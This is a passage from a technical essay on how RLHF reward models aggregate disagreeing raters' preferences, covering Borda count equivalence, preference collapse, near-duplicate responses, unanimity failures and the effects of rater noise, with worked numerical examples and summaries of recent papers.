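The proof needs the loss to have a minimum at finite scores. Lester Ford found the condition for this in 1957, and *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) restates it. For every split of the responses into two groups, each group must contain a response that beats one from the other group at least once. A response that every rater prefers to all the rest breaks this condition. For such cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty on the square of each score. The penalty adds a multiple of t to f, but f still increases, so the ranking still follows Borda.

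Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, according to *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022), and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. Zermelo was working on tournament results. If every player meets every other equally often, the first-order condition implies that the fitted strengths rank the players by number of wins, as a league table does. Halpern and colleagues trace the condition from Zermelo through Ford, Henry Daniels (1969) and Thomas Jech (1983). Daniels also noticed a link between the model and what *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) identifies as a simple form of PageRank, the method Google later used to rank web pages.

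All of these writers assumed that each player has a single strength and that these strengths determine the true chances of winning. Raters who disagree often break that assumption, as the five raters do. In 2009, Anderson and colleagues published the version closest to the theorem above, and Siththaranjan and colleagues stated it for RLHF in 2023, with the rater's identity as hidden context.

### What the rule rewards

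Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring broad acceptability over depth of support. A response that no group strongly objects to can beat one with majority support, and polarising responses rank lower.

The example supports a defense of the rule. The two raters who prefer B to A also place C between them, which suggests that they mind A more than the other three mind B. Borda count gives B a two-point lead from each of these two raters and A a one-point lead from each of the other three, so B wins by 4 to 3. The economist Eric Maskin defended the rule along these lines in 2025, arguing that Arrow's independence condition is too strict because it excludes this kind of evidence about how much voters care.

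The classic criticism, which Halpern and colleagues attribute to Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, is that the rule favors bland options. Suppose a prompt asks about a divisive political question, and answers X and Y take opposite sides. Half the raters rank X first, then an evasive answer, then an off-topic one, then Y. The other half swap X and Y. Out of a possible three points, the evasive answer averages 2, while X and Y average 1.5 each. The evasive answer therefore gets the highest reward, although it is nobody's first choice and would only tie with X or Y in a direct vote.

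Without the off-topic answer, all three would tie. Borda count's protection against polarising responses depends on which other responses raters compare. With only two responses, as in the college chatbot's Pell Grant question, Borda count is the same as a majority vote. The next section covers how adding or removing responses changes the order.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove a formula that shows exactly how the Borda score differs from average utility. The Borda score replaces each rater's utility for a response with the share of all responses that the rater likes less, counting ties as half, and averages these shares over the raters. So pooled training in effect uses one place in a rater's ranking as a common unit, which counts the same for every rater however much it matters to them.

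This flattens strong preferences. If a rater's utilities follow a bell curve, moving from an average response to one a standard deviation better raises the share by 34 percentage points, while moving from two standard deviations above average to three raises it by only 2. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the flattening hurts low-income students in the college example, but also that a system that gave full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

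### Regression on numerical ratings

A developer could instead ask each rater to report the utility of each response as a number, then fit the reward by least squares, which chooses the scores that minimise the sum of squared errors. The number that minimises this sum for a set of ratings is their mean, so the fitted reward is the average utility across raters. This holds even if the raters disagree completely and the model has no information about who they are.

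The two methods can differ even when the majority agrees with average utility. Suppose three raters value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, and the other two value B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0. The averages are 6 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. A majority agrees with this order on every pair, but training on comparisons still puts B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist, so checking that most raters prefer the option with the higher average does not guarantee that comparison training will rank options by average utility.

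The comparisons alone don't determine which response has the higher average. If the three raters valued A at 2 and B at 1.9, they would still prefer A, but B's average would be 1.94 and A's would be 1.2.

Each rater's utility for a response can be written as the average utility plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two methods rank responses identically if the deviations are independent between responses and have the same distribution for each, provided that distribution meets a mild condition, as normal and uniform distributions do. The share of raters who prefer one response to another then depends only on the difference between their average utilities, so a response with a higher average also has a higher Borda score. Careless mistakes by raters might come close to meeting these conditions. The conditions fail when some responses divide people and others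 do not, as in the example, where A is worth either 10 or 0 while everyone's value for B is 1 or 2.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation with responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's number was its utility for everyone. From 0.8 upwards, half the raters got twice the number and the other half got zero, so the average utility still equaled the number. The scores learned from comparisons closely followed the Borda scores and departed from the average utilities. For example, the response numbered 1 has the highest average utility, but its Borda score is 0.55, the same as that of a response worth 0.45 to everyone.

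They also studied real preference data, where the hidden context was the raters' instructions. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together, then used them to score pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained on helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of the prompts, the model trained on harmlessness data for 4%, and the model trained on both for 25%. The researchers' explanation is that a harmful answer that does what the user asked scores high on helpfulness, and pooled training adds this to its low score on harmlessness. The result fits the theorem but does not test it directly, because they did not compute Borda scores for these answers.

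Even so, numerical ratings are not the obvious choice, because people struggle to give consistent fine-grained scores and averaging requires raters to use a common unit. Multiplying all of one rater's numbers by ten can change which response has the highest average, but it does not change the Borda scores.

### From small gaps to lost views

Training the policy against the score shifts it toward responses with higher Borda scores. The exact solution from the first section multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues point out that a response with a higher Borda score therefore always gets a larger multiplier. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the Borda winner.

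In the five-rater example, suppose the starting model is equally likely to give A, B or C. With λ = 1, the trained policy gives B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. With λ = 0.1, it gives B 95% of the time and A less than 5%, although three of the five raters prefer A.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out the case of two responses. Each response ends up with a probability proportional to its starting probability times its share of the raters raised to the power 1/λ. They report that this power is 10 or even 100. At a power of 10, a 60–40 split among raters becomes about 98–2, as does a 51–49 split at a power of 100. The same formula applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

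A high power also removes harmless variety. If people have no preference between two synonyms, raters will split about evenly, and a policy with the same split would use both words. Under a high power, a chance majority of one or two percentage points is enough to make the policy use one of them nearly always.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this problem preference collapse. The bias they study comes from the starting model. Suppose that model gives A 99% of the time, and 80% of raters prefer B. With λ = 1, the odds of B to A after training are (1/99) × 4, so the policy still gives A about 96% of the time. If the starting model never gives B, the trained policy won't either, however large the reward. Xiao and colleagues observed collapse in experiments on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and showed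 that replacing the KL divergence with other measures of the same general family does not prevent it.

Halpern and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any narrowing of the policy that amplifies majority views. The two causes call for opposite changes to λ. Lowering λ weakens the tendencies the policy inherits from the starting model but exaggerates the raters' majorities, while raising it preserves more of the raters' disagreement but also more of those tendencies.

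### Answering as a random rater would

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes pooled training in a way that at first seems to contradict the Borda theorem. The model in the paper answers queries, each with a prompt and two possible responses, by picking a response with the probability that its fitted scores imply. Under the paper's assumptions, everyone's expected welfare is the same as if the model had answered each query by drawing one of its raters at random and choosing as that rater would.

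They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, such as its length or tone, with weights that vary between people. The reward model is a weighted sum of the same features. They also assume that the model meets the same mix of queries after training as the raters did during it. The first-order condition then has one equation for each feature:

average over queries of [(fitted probability − share of raters) × (difference in the feature between the two responses)] = 0.

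Both probabilities are for the first response in the pair. The equation implies that the fitted model's choices and the random rater's choices contain the same average amount of every feature. Since a person's utility is a weighted sum of the features, multiplying each feature's equation by that person's weight on it and adding the results shows that the person gets the same average utility from both. This holds separately for each person, so it doesn't depend on a common unit of utility across people.

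If the features only identify the response, every response has its own free score and the equation becomes the one in the Borda proof. In the five-rater example, with the three pairs equally likely as queries, a random rater picks A in 60% of the queries that pair it with B and 60% of those that pair it with C, which is 40% of all queries. The fitted model picks A 42% of the time against B and 78% against C, which is also 40% of all queries. Both pick B in about 47% of queries and C in about 13%. The two can differ widely on a single pair (the fitted model chooses C over B 18% of the time, and no rater would), but the differences cancel over the whole set of queries.

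The Borda theorem and the random-rater result therefore come from the same equation. The theorem gives the order of the scores, and the random-rater result describes the responses people get when the model chooses in proportion to those scores. Once training sharpens the policy, its choices no longer match a random rater's. A policy that always picks the higher-scoring response would choose B over A every time, while a random rater would choose A three times in five.

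The equivalence also applies only to choices between two responses, whereas a chatbot chooses from a huge range of them. In the last example, even without sharpening, the policy with λ = 1 gives C 11% of the time when choosing among all three responses, but a random rater choosing among the same three would never pick C.

Even where the equivalence holds, the welfare it guarantees can be low. If raters always choose the response they prefer, and each labels the same proportion of every kind of query, pooled training amounts to a random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one person to decide. People who supply more labels are more likely to be picked. In the earlier chatbot example, 80% of users gained 1 unit of utility from response B and 20% gained 10 from A. A random rater chooses B four times in five. Compared with a coin toss, this leaves each majority user 0.3 better off and each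 minority user 3 worse off, for an average loss of 0.36. Always giving A would bring an average gain of 0.6 over the coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that total welfare under a random dictatorship can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best achievable. The cause, as in this example, is a small group with strong preferences facing a large group with weak ones.

They did not find this pattern in four datasets of real choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. In those data, a random dictatorship with equal weights lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. Among the 2,387 people in the chatbot data, welfare under pooled training varied widely. Both pooled training and the policy with the highest total welfare left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The researchers calculated these outcomes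 from preferences they had fitted to 15 features of the responses, without training a language model, and they do not claim that 15 features are enough in practice.

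## How the choice of responses and the limits of the model change the ranking

Because Borda count scores each response against the others that raters compared, the ranking depends on which responses the developer sampled. In the five-rater example, the fitted scores put B ahead of A by 0.31. If the developer never samples C, only the 3–2 vote between A and B remains, and the fit puts A ahead by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

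Adding C reverses the order of A and B because C loses to B unanimously but to A only by 3 to 2. Pooled training therefore violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The reversal can occur only if no single set of scores reproduces every vote share exactly. If one set did, it would minimize the loss for any selection of responses, and removing C would not change the gap between A and B. The effect of the selection therefore depends on how much raters disagree and what they disagree about.

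In economics and psychology, one person's choices satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives if the odds of picking A over B stay the same when a third option is added. The Bradley–Terry model assumes this when extended to choices among three or more responses. Suppose a rater is equally likely to pick A or B, and the developer adds a paraphrase of B. The rater may still pick A half the time and each version of B a quarter of the time. A model fitted to these choices scores A higher than either version of B by ln 2, although the rater likes them equally. In 2023, Xu and others studied duplicates among the responses shown to raters, mostly in three-way comparisons.

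### Near-duplicate responses

Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model puts most of its probability on a few kinds of answer, so a sample of its responses repeats the same answer with different wording, order or length. Removing exact copies is easy, but paraphrases are harder to catch. The number of versions of an answer that raters see depends on the sampling and filtering, and is weak evidence of what people want.

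The number of versions of a response can still change the scores. Suppose the sample in the five-rater example contains several paraphrases of C, raters split evenly between any two of them, and raters compare every pair of responses in the sample equally often.

| Versions of C in the sample | Fitted lead of B over A |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.41 |
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1.10 |

Each extra version of C adds another response that everyone ranks below B. Adding paraphrases of A has the opposite effect, so with one version of C and three added paraphrases of A, A moves back ahead of B.

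Nicolaus Tideman introduced independence of clones in 1987 as a test for voting rules: adding a duplicate of a candidate should not change the result. Borda count was already known to fail it. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt the test to reward models, where duplicates are rarely exact. They represent each response as a point in space, for example by its embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every sample of responses and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 with the following property. Whenever the developer adds a response within ε of one already in the sample,

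- the scores of the two near-duplicates differ by at most δ, and
- the score of every response already in the sample changes by at most δ.

This is stricter than Tideman's condition because all the scores must stay the same, not just the winner. Procaccia and colleagues apply it only when the vote shares in the data match those in the population. When they don't match, a near-duplicate might add useful labels, and the scores should change. They prove that standard Bradley–Terry training, with the usual penalty on squared scores, is not robust in this sense.

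### Weighting responses by the space around them

Their remedy gives each response a weight, w, equal to the fraction of the whole space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the sample. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two weights:

loss = sum over pairs (y, z) of w(y) × w(z) × P(y, z) × ln(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))),

where P(y, z) is the share of raters who prefer y to z. The sum takes each pair in both orders, and the penalty on squared scores uses the same weights.

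Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with a unit square. Responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A near-duplicate of the third response, added at (0.9, 1), takes over most of that response's region, so the original's weight drops to 0.025 and the near-duplicate gets 0.395. Their combined weight of 0.42 is close to the 0.375 the original had before, and the weights of the other two responses fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

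Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is robust to approximate clones if no rater's reward changes abruptly between nearby responses. The loss ranks responses by a weighted Borda score, in which a win against an isolated response counts for more than a win against one of many paraphrases. If the sampled responses are evenly spread, all the weights are equal and the method reduces to standard training. They interpret the weighted loss as an estimate of the standard loss on all possible responses, where each unsampled response is assigned the votes of its nearest sampled neighbor.

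The developer still has to choose the embedding, the measure of distance and the boundaries of the space. In the five-rater example, if A, B and the versions of C each take up a third of the space, B's lead stays at 0.31 however many versions of C there are. If the versions of C together take up less than a fifth of the space, A ranks above B. Two developers with the same votes but different embeddings could therefore train toward different answers. The smoothness assumption also depends on the embedding. Two answers that differ only in the dose of a medicine may lie close together, but the difference would matter a great deal to a patient.

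Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave descriptions about romance the highest average reward on the original data, but gave art the highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weighted loss, the averages for all three topics barely changed. The reversal can therefore happen with a neural network and realistic text. But the researchers chose the duplicates and simulated the raters, and they say the test does not show how common clones are in practice. They also note that the theory assumes many votes on every pair, whereas a newly generated response often appears in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses before fitting the reward model.

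Methods that don't use scores can also have this problem. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change maximal lotteries, which a later section covers, but Halpern and colleagues point out that adding near-copies can, however similar they are to the original.

### When every rater prefers the response that scores lower

The Borda theorem assumes that each response can have any score. Under that assumption, if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score, because it does at least as well as the other against every third response and wins the comparison between the two. Social choice theorists call this property unanimity or Pareto optimality. Arrow included it among his conditions, and every standard voting rule satisfies it.

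A real reward model computes all its scores from the text with one set of parameters, so changing the score of one response changes others too. In the simplest case, developers keep the embedding fixed and train only the last layer, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. For an embedding with two numbers, or features, the reward is

r(y) = θ₁φ₁(y) + θ₂φ₂(y),

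where φ₁(y) and φ₂(y) are the features of response y and θ₁ and θ₂ are the learned weights.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how such a model can go wrong with only one rater. To illustrate the paper's example with numbers, suppose response X has features (1, 0), Y has (0, 0) and Z has (−0.1, 0.1). The rater's weights are (0.5, 1), so X is worth 0.5 to the rater, Z 0.05 and Y 0. The developer fits the logistic loss to the rater's three comparisons, subject to θ₁² + θ₂² = 1.

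The learned gap between X and Y is θ₁, and the gap between X and Z is 1.1θ₁ − 0.1θ₂, so a large θ₁ widens both. The gap between Z and Y is only 0.1(θ₂ − θ₁), so it stays small whatever the weights are. The loss is lowest, at 1.34, with weights of about (0.998, 0.055), where X scores 1.00, Y 0 and Z −0.09. The model therefore ranks Y above Z, although its only rater prefers Z. Weights that put Z above Y have a loss of at least 1.49, because lower confidence in the two large comparisons adds more loss than ranking Z and Y correctly removes.

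Hollender and Kraiczy describe the limit on the weights as a budget. Comparisons have the most influence over how it is divided among the features when they point in common directions or when the two responses have very different features. Without the limit, the developer could keep scaling up the rater's own weights, and the model would get all three comparisons right.

Disagreement among raters creates a similar limit, because large reward gaps between responses that divide them raise the loss. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this can violate unanimity, meaning that training ranks one response below another that every rater likes less. They study linear social choice, where each rater's preferences follow some weighted sum of the features and the learned reward must be a weighted sum too. Responses and raters that produce this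 failure exist for every convex loss that gets smaller as the preferred response's lead grows from zero, including the logistic loss. Collecting more labels would not prevent the failure, because the proof assumes the developer already has every rater's complete ranking.

Their construction uses six responses. The first three are K at (2, 1), L at (1, 1) and M at (0, 0). Suppose 60% of raters have weights (1, 1) and rank them K, L, M, while 40% have weights (−1, 0) and rank them in reverse. The loss is lowest when K leads L by 0.27 and L leads M by 0.27, which requires weights of about (0.27, 0). The second feature then has no effect on the reward, although it matters to 60% of the raters.

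Next, we add a near-copy of each response. The copies of K and L are 0.01 to the left of the originals, and the copy of M is at (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups of raters value M's copy at 0.01 and M at 0, so everyone prefers the copy. The learned weights hardly change, because K, L and M differ from one another in features much more than each differs from its copy. The first feature still has much more weight than the second, so the copy's negative value on the first feature gives it a lower score than M.

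Ge and colleagues prove that with linear rewards, every rule that uses only the majority's verdict for each pair violates unanimity in some case. Such a rule treats a 51% majority and a unanimous vote alike. When no weights can satisfy all the majorities, the rule has to override at least one, with no information about which were unanimous.

### Richer models and more even data

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model, one that is a polynomial of the features of any fixed degree. Three raters and two features are enough. In their example, two raters share one ranking, and the third disagrees with them on every pair except one.

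The proof first places the two responses in the unanimous pair at the same point and finds the best free scores for all responses. It then positions the other responses so that a simple downward-sloping function of the features produces exactly those scores, and includes enough of them that no other polynomial of the same degree fits as well. Finally, it moves one of the pair slightly in the direction that all three raters prefer. The best polynomial changes very little, so it still slopes downward there and gives the preferred response the lower score.

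Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer and a limit on the size of the parameters. The counterexamples use more responses when the model is more flexible. For polynomials of degree d, they use d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree two and 112 for degree ten. So every model has a counterexample, but a sufficiently flexible model could handle any particular set of responses. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

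Better data may help more than a bigger model. Hollender and Kraiczy consider linear rewards and represent each comparison as an arrow from the features of one response to those of the other. They prove that unanimity holds for every possible pair of responses, including pairs that no one has compared, if the arrows point in all directions equally often and have the same length, provided that at least two raters want different things. A developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling the arrows before computing the loss. Even coverage is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Both conditions matter, since unanimity can fail if the arrows cover all directions evenly but are longer in some directions than in others.

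Halpern and colleagues argue that a method that violates a unanimous preference ignores the clearest signal raters can give, even though hundreds of raters rarely agree unanimously on a hard question. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that unanimity is more common in Constitutional AI and similar methods, where the "raters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If one response is both more helpful and less toxic than another, the reward model can still score it lower.

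All of these counterexamples are mathematical constructions, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. They prove that training can reverse a unanimous preference, but they don't estimate how often it does. Reward models for chatbots have far more parameters than the constructions, and developers often train the embedding along with the last layer. Both differences could reduce the problem. But the training data for these models contain only a tiny fraction of the possible comparisons, and nobody arranges the data to cover all directions evenly. A developer could measure how often reversals happen by collecting several labels per pair and counting how often the reward model contradicts a unanimous verdict, although with only a few raters some unanimous verdicts would occur by chance.

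### A voting rule for linear rewards

Ge and colleagues propose replacing the loss with a voting rule. It builds on the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests each one wins. Sometimes no weights in a linear reward can produce the Copeland ranking, so the proposed rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, fills the ranking one place at a time. It considers only rankings that some weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses that come first in at least one of these rankings, it gives first place to the one with the most majority wins. It then fills second place the same way, keeping the first fixed, and so on. At least one suitable ranking always exists, since each rater's own ranking respects every unanimous preference.

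In the five-rater example, three raters submitted the ranking A, B, C. A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none. The rule returns the ranking A, B, C, whereas pooled training put B first.

Ge and colleagues prove that the rule has four properties:

- It respects unanimity.
- If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and a linear reward can produce it, the rule returns that ranking. Standard training fails this test too.
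- A response that most raters rank first comes first.
- If the winning response moves up in some rater's ranking, it still wins.

This rule lacks another property, separability, so two groups of raters can each get the same ranking on their own but a different one when the developer combines the groups. Ge and colleagues also tried adapting the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual pairwise judgments. Their linear version is separable but violates unanimity, and requiring unanimity makes it lose separability.

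Hollender and Kraiczy question whether developers should want the ranking to follow the majority on every pair. Suppose raters fall into two groups that weigh the features differently, and the comparisons cover all directions evenly. A rule that follows the majority must then use the first group's weights if that group has 51% of raters, and only the second group's weights if the first group's share falls to 49%. A compromise between the two sets of weights may be better.

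The computation is manageable for small samples. To check whether a response can take a given place in the ranking, the rule solves a linear program, which either finds weights that satisfy a list of inequalities or shows that none exist. The number of programs grows with the square of the number of responses, so ranking 1,000 responses could take about 500,000 programs. The rule also requires data on which preferences are unanimous and which response in each pair the majority prefers, but typical datasets contain only a few comparisons per rater. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this from a sample of raters, or fitting weights for each rater to fill in their missing comparisons.

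This rule is not enough to produce a usable reward model, for two reasons. Its guarantees cover only the responses in the sample, but the learned weights will also score new ones. The rule also returns only a ranking, which many different weights can produce. Training a policy requires knowing how far apart the scores are, and the rule does not determine this.

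## How strength of preference enters, and what ratings reveal about it

Most of the examples so far assumed that each rater always chooses the response they prefer, so strength of preference could not affect the fitted scores. Real raters sometimes contradict themselves, and they do so more often when two responses seem close, so their inconsistency gives some information about how strong their preferences are.

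The chatbot example shows how much of this information reaches the scores. For 80% of users, B is worth 1 unit of utility more than A, and for the other 20%, A is worth 10 more than B. Suppose that each rater now follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, so that a rater for whom B is worth d more than A picks B with probability σ(d). A majority rater then picks B 73.1% of the time and a minority rater 0.005% of the time. The pooled share for B is

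0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.585.

The fitted gap is ln(0.585/0.415) ≈ 0.34 in favor of B, although average utility favors A by 1.2.

Noise has cut B's lead by about three quarters from 1.39, its value with perfectly consistent raters, because majority raters sometimes vote for A while minority raters almost never vote for B. But the minority supplies only 20% of the votes, and a preference of 10 already wins nearly all of them for A, so raising it to 100 would lower B's share by only nine votes in a million. The result now depends on how strongly the majority prefers B. If the majority's gap were below 0.51, B would get less than 62.5% of the majority's votes and less than half of all votes, so A would score higher.

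The cause is the shape of the logistic curve, which is almost a straight line with a slope of ¼ for small gaps and then flattens. If the curve stayed straight, each rater would shift the vote in proportion to the strength of their preference, and the response with the higher average utility would win. The table shows the gap that would produce the same votes on a straight line.

| Rater's gap in utility | Chance of choosing the preferred response | Equivalent gap on a straight line |
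|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.52 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 1.81 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.00 |

No preference can count for more than 2. In the example, the majority contributes 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.74 and the minority 0.2 × 2.00 = 0.40, so B leads by 0.34.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, point out that if 70% of users prefer an option by 1 unit, pooled training chooses that option however much the other 30% lose from it. They also show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the feature differences between responses are normally distributed, pooled training recovers a weighted average of the raters' own preferences. The flattening gives each rater a weight equal to the average of σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), the variance of that rater's choices, so raters who choose almost at random get the most weight and raters who almost never waver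 get almost none.

Aouad and colleagues overstate the effect when they conclude that training ignores the people who care most. The weight on a rater's preferences falls about as fast as those preferences grow stronger, so the rater's pull on the result, which is the product of the two, levels off instead of vanishing. With features of unit variance, a rater whose preferences are ten times as strong as another's pulls about 1.9 times as hard, and one whose preferences are a hundred times as strong pulls hardly any harder than that.

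### Randomness as a unit

If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, utility has a natural unit. One unit is the gap at which a person picks the response they prefer about 73% of the time. In principle, we can measure a rater's utilities in this unit by asking them the same questions many times.

Edgeworth's unit of pleasure, the smallest increment a person can notice, also depends on how well that person can tell options apart. If a noticeable difference is one that a person judges correctly three times out of four, it equals ln 3, or about 1.1, units of logistic choice noise for everyone. Ng's modern defense of Edgeworth's approach therefore applies to measuring preferences in units of choice noise, as does the objection that this gives more weight to people with finer discrimination.

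The objection is stronger for raters than for people enjoying their own incomes. How consistently someone rates depends on how fast they read, how tired they are, what they earn per task and whether the text is in their first language. Suppose two raters care equally about getting the better answer, but a careful one picks it 95% of the time and a hurried one 73%. The model gives the careful rater a gap of 2.94 and the hurried rater a gap of 1, so the careful rater counts about three times as much in the average.

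Differences in how carefully raters work can also decide a vote. Suppose 60% of raters prefer B and 40% prefer A, all equally strongly. If those who prefer B work quickly and pick it 60% of the time, while those who prefer A work slowly and pick it 95% of the time, B gets 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 38% of the votes. A reward model trained on the pooled votes then favors A, although most raters prefer B.

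A rater's choices determine only the ratio of their strength of preference to their noise. In the chatbot example, the minority's gap of 10 could mean that these users care ten times as much as the majority or that they answer with a tenth of the randomness. If they answer with less randomness, their utilities should be divided by 10, and B then has the higher average (see the section on comparing people's preferences). Aouad and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by assuming that everyone's choices have noise of the same scale, which is itself an interpersonal comparison. This assumption gives careful readers more influence. That may be reasonable when a question has a correct answer, since they are more likely to find it, but there is no obvious reason for it when raters want different things.

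### Equal votes, different totals

Even if everyone's noise is equal, pooled comparisons do not determine which response has the higher average utility. In the chatbot example, A has the higher average by 1.2, but the 58.5% share for B could also come from a population in which every rater prefers B by 0.34. Collecting more labels would measure the 58.5% more precisely but would not show which population produced it.

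Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this result for raters who always choose the response they prefer, and Procaccia and colleagues extended it to Bradley–Terry raters. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) generalises it to any continuous link between utility and choice, given at least two responses and two types of rater. Halpern and colleagues note the exception, a linear link. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives an example from a 2011 model by Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia, in which each person votes for an option with a probability equal to their utility for it. Each option's vote total is then an unbiased estimate of its total utility, and with enough voters the best option wins.

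Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of rater. The first type values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, yet medium beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons. The third type's mild preference for medium over long affects the comparison rate almost in proportion to its strength, while the first type's strong preference for long has a limited effect because a rater can't choose long more than 100% of the time.

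They also looked for such reversals in surveys by the Pew Research Center. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four possible answers. The researchers divided respondents into Republican-leaning, Democratic-leaning and neither, and estimated how much each group valued each answer. The average across respondents ranked "not at all likely" first. Borda count ranked the next answer up the scale first, although each group ranked it second or third. This evidence is indirect because the researchers had only one answer per person and inferred a group's strength of preference from how lopsided its answers were, which measures disagreement within the group rather than how much any member cares.

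### What a single reward can represent

Suppose a developer learns every type's reward from its choices. Adding 5 to all of one type's rewards leaves that type's choices unchanged, so a rule for combining rewards should rank the responses the same way after such a change. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak technical conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement.

Max-min and the Nash product fail it because both depend on where each person's zero lies, as the second section showed. A developer could set the zero by choosing one response and declaring it worth nothing to everyone. Aouad and colleagues include such an "outside option" in their model. But assuming that everyone values a response at zero is a further comparison between people, which raters' choices cannot confirm.

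The proposition doesn't determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues take the plain average as the natural choice because unequal weights need strong justification, but they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. They also don't think a policy trained on the average truly represents what the group wants.

### Correcting for disagreement

Since anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average reward, Shirali and colleagues examine how much extra information about raters a developer needs. They start from an approximation. Let m be the average gap between two responses across raters and V the variance of those gaps. The share of raters who pick the first response is then approximately

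σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function, a measure of how sharply it bends. Pooled training in effect keeps the first term and treats the result as exact. The second term is negative when m is positive and positive when m is negative, so disagreement pulls the share toward one half, and a developer who ignores it will underestimate the average gap.

Anonymous data with one label per person cannot reveal V either, but two labels from the same person can. If a randomly chosen rater from the mixed population of the chatbot example answers the same question twice, the chance of picking B both times is 0.8 × 0.731² ≈ 43%. In the uniform population, where everyone prefers B by 0.34, the chance is 0.585² ≈ 34%. The excess over 34% measures how much raters differ from one another. Raters need not repeat a question, because a model trained on pairs of different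 questions answered by the same person can be used to estimate how a person would answer one question twice.

The corrected formula can be added to DPO, which skips the separate reward model. In a small simulation with 40 possible responses and three equally common types of rater, ordinary DPO favored responses midway between the types' tastes, while DPO with the correction favored the two regions where the average reward was highest.

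The formula is an expansion around the average, so it works best when raters' gaps lie close together. In the chatbot example, they are widely spread, with an average of 1.2 in favor of A and a variance of 19.4. The formula therefore gives B a share of about 1.16, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

An exact method exists, but it needs much more information. Suppose the types are equally common and one rater of each type labels every pair of responses. The odds that all of them pick A rather than all of them picking B are the product of their individual odds. The logarithm of those odds is the sum of everyone's gaps between A and B, which is the quantity a utilitarian wants.

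In a panel of four majority raters and one minority rater, the gaps sum to 10 − 4 = 6 in favor of A, so a unanimous verdict for A is e⁶, or about 400, times as likely as one for B. Training only on unanimous panels therefore favors the right response, but only about one panel in 190 is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of rater, any loss that trains the policy directly on such labels and reliably leads to the best policy must discard every panel that disagrees.

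The researchers tested the unanimous-panel loss by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3-8B language model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They replaced the original labels with those of three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The learned reward agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for standard reward learning. Policies trained directly agreed on 71.7%, compared with 67.4%. The simulation redrew the three types' choices until they agreed on each pair, which a developer cannot do with people. The gain of about four points therefore shows how the method performs when unanimous labels are plentiful.

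### When the majority and the average agree

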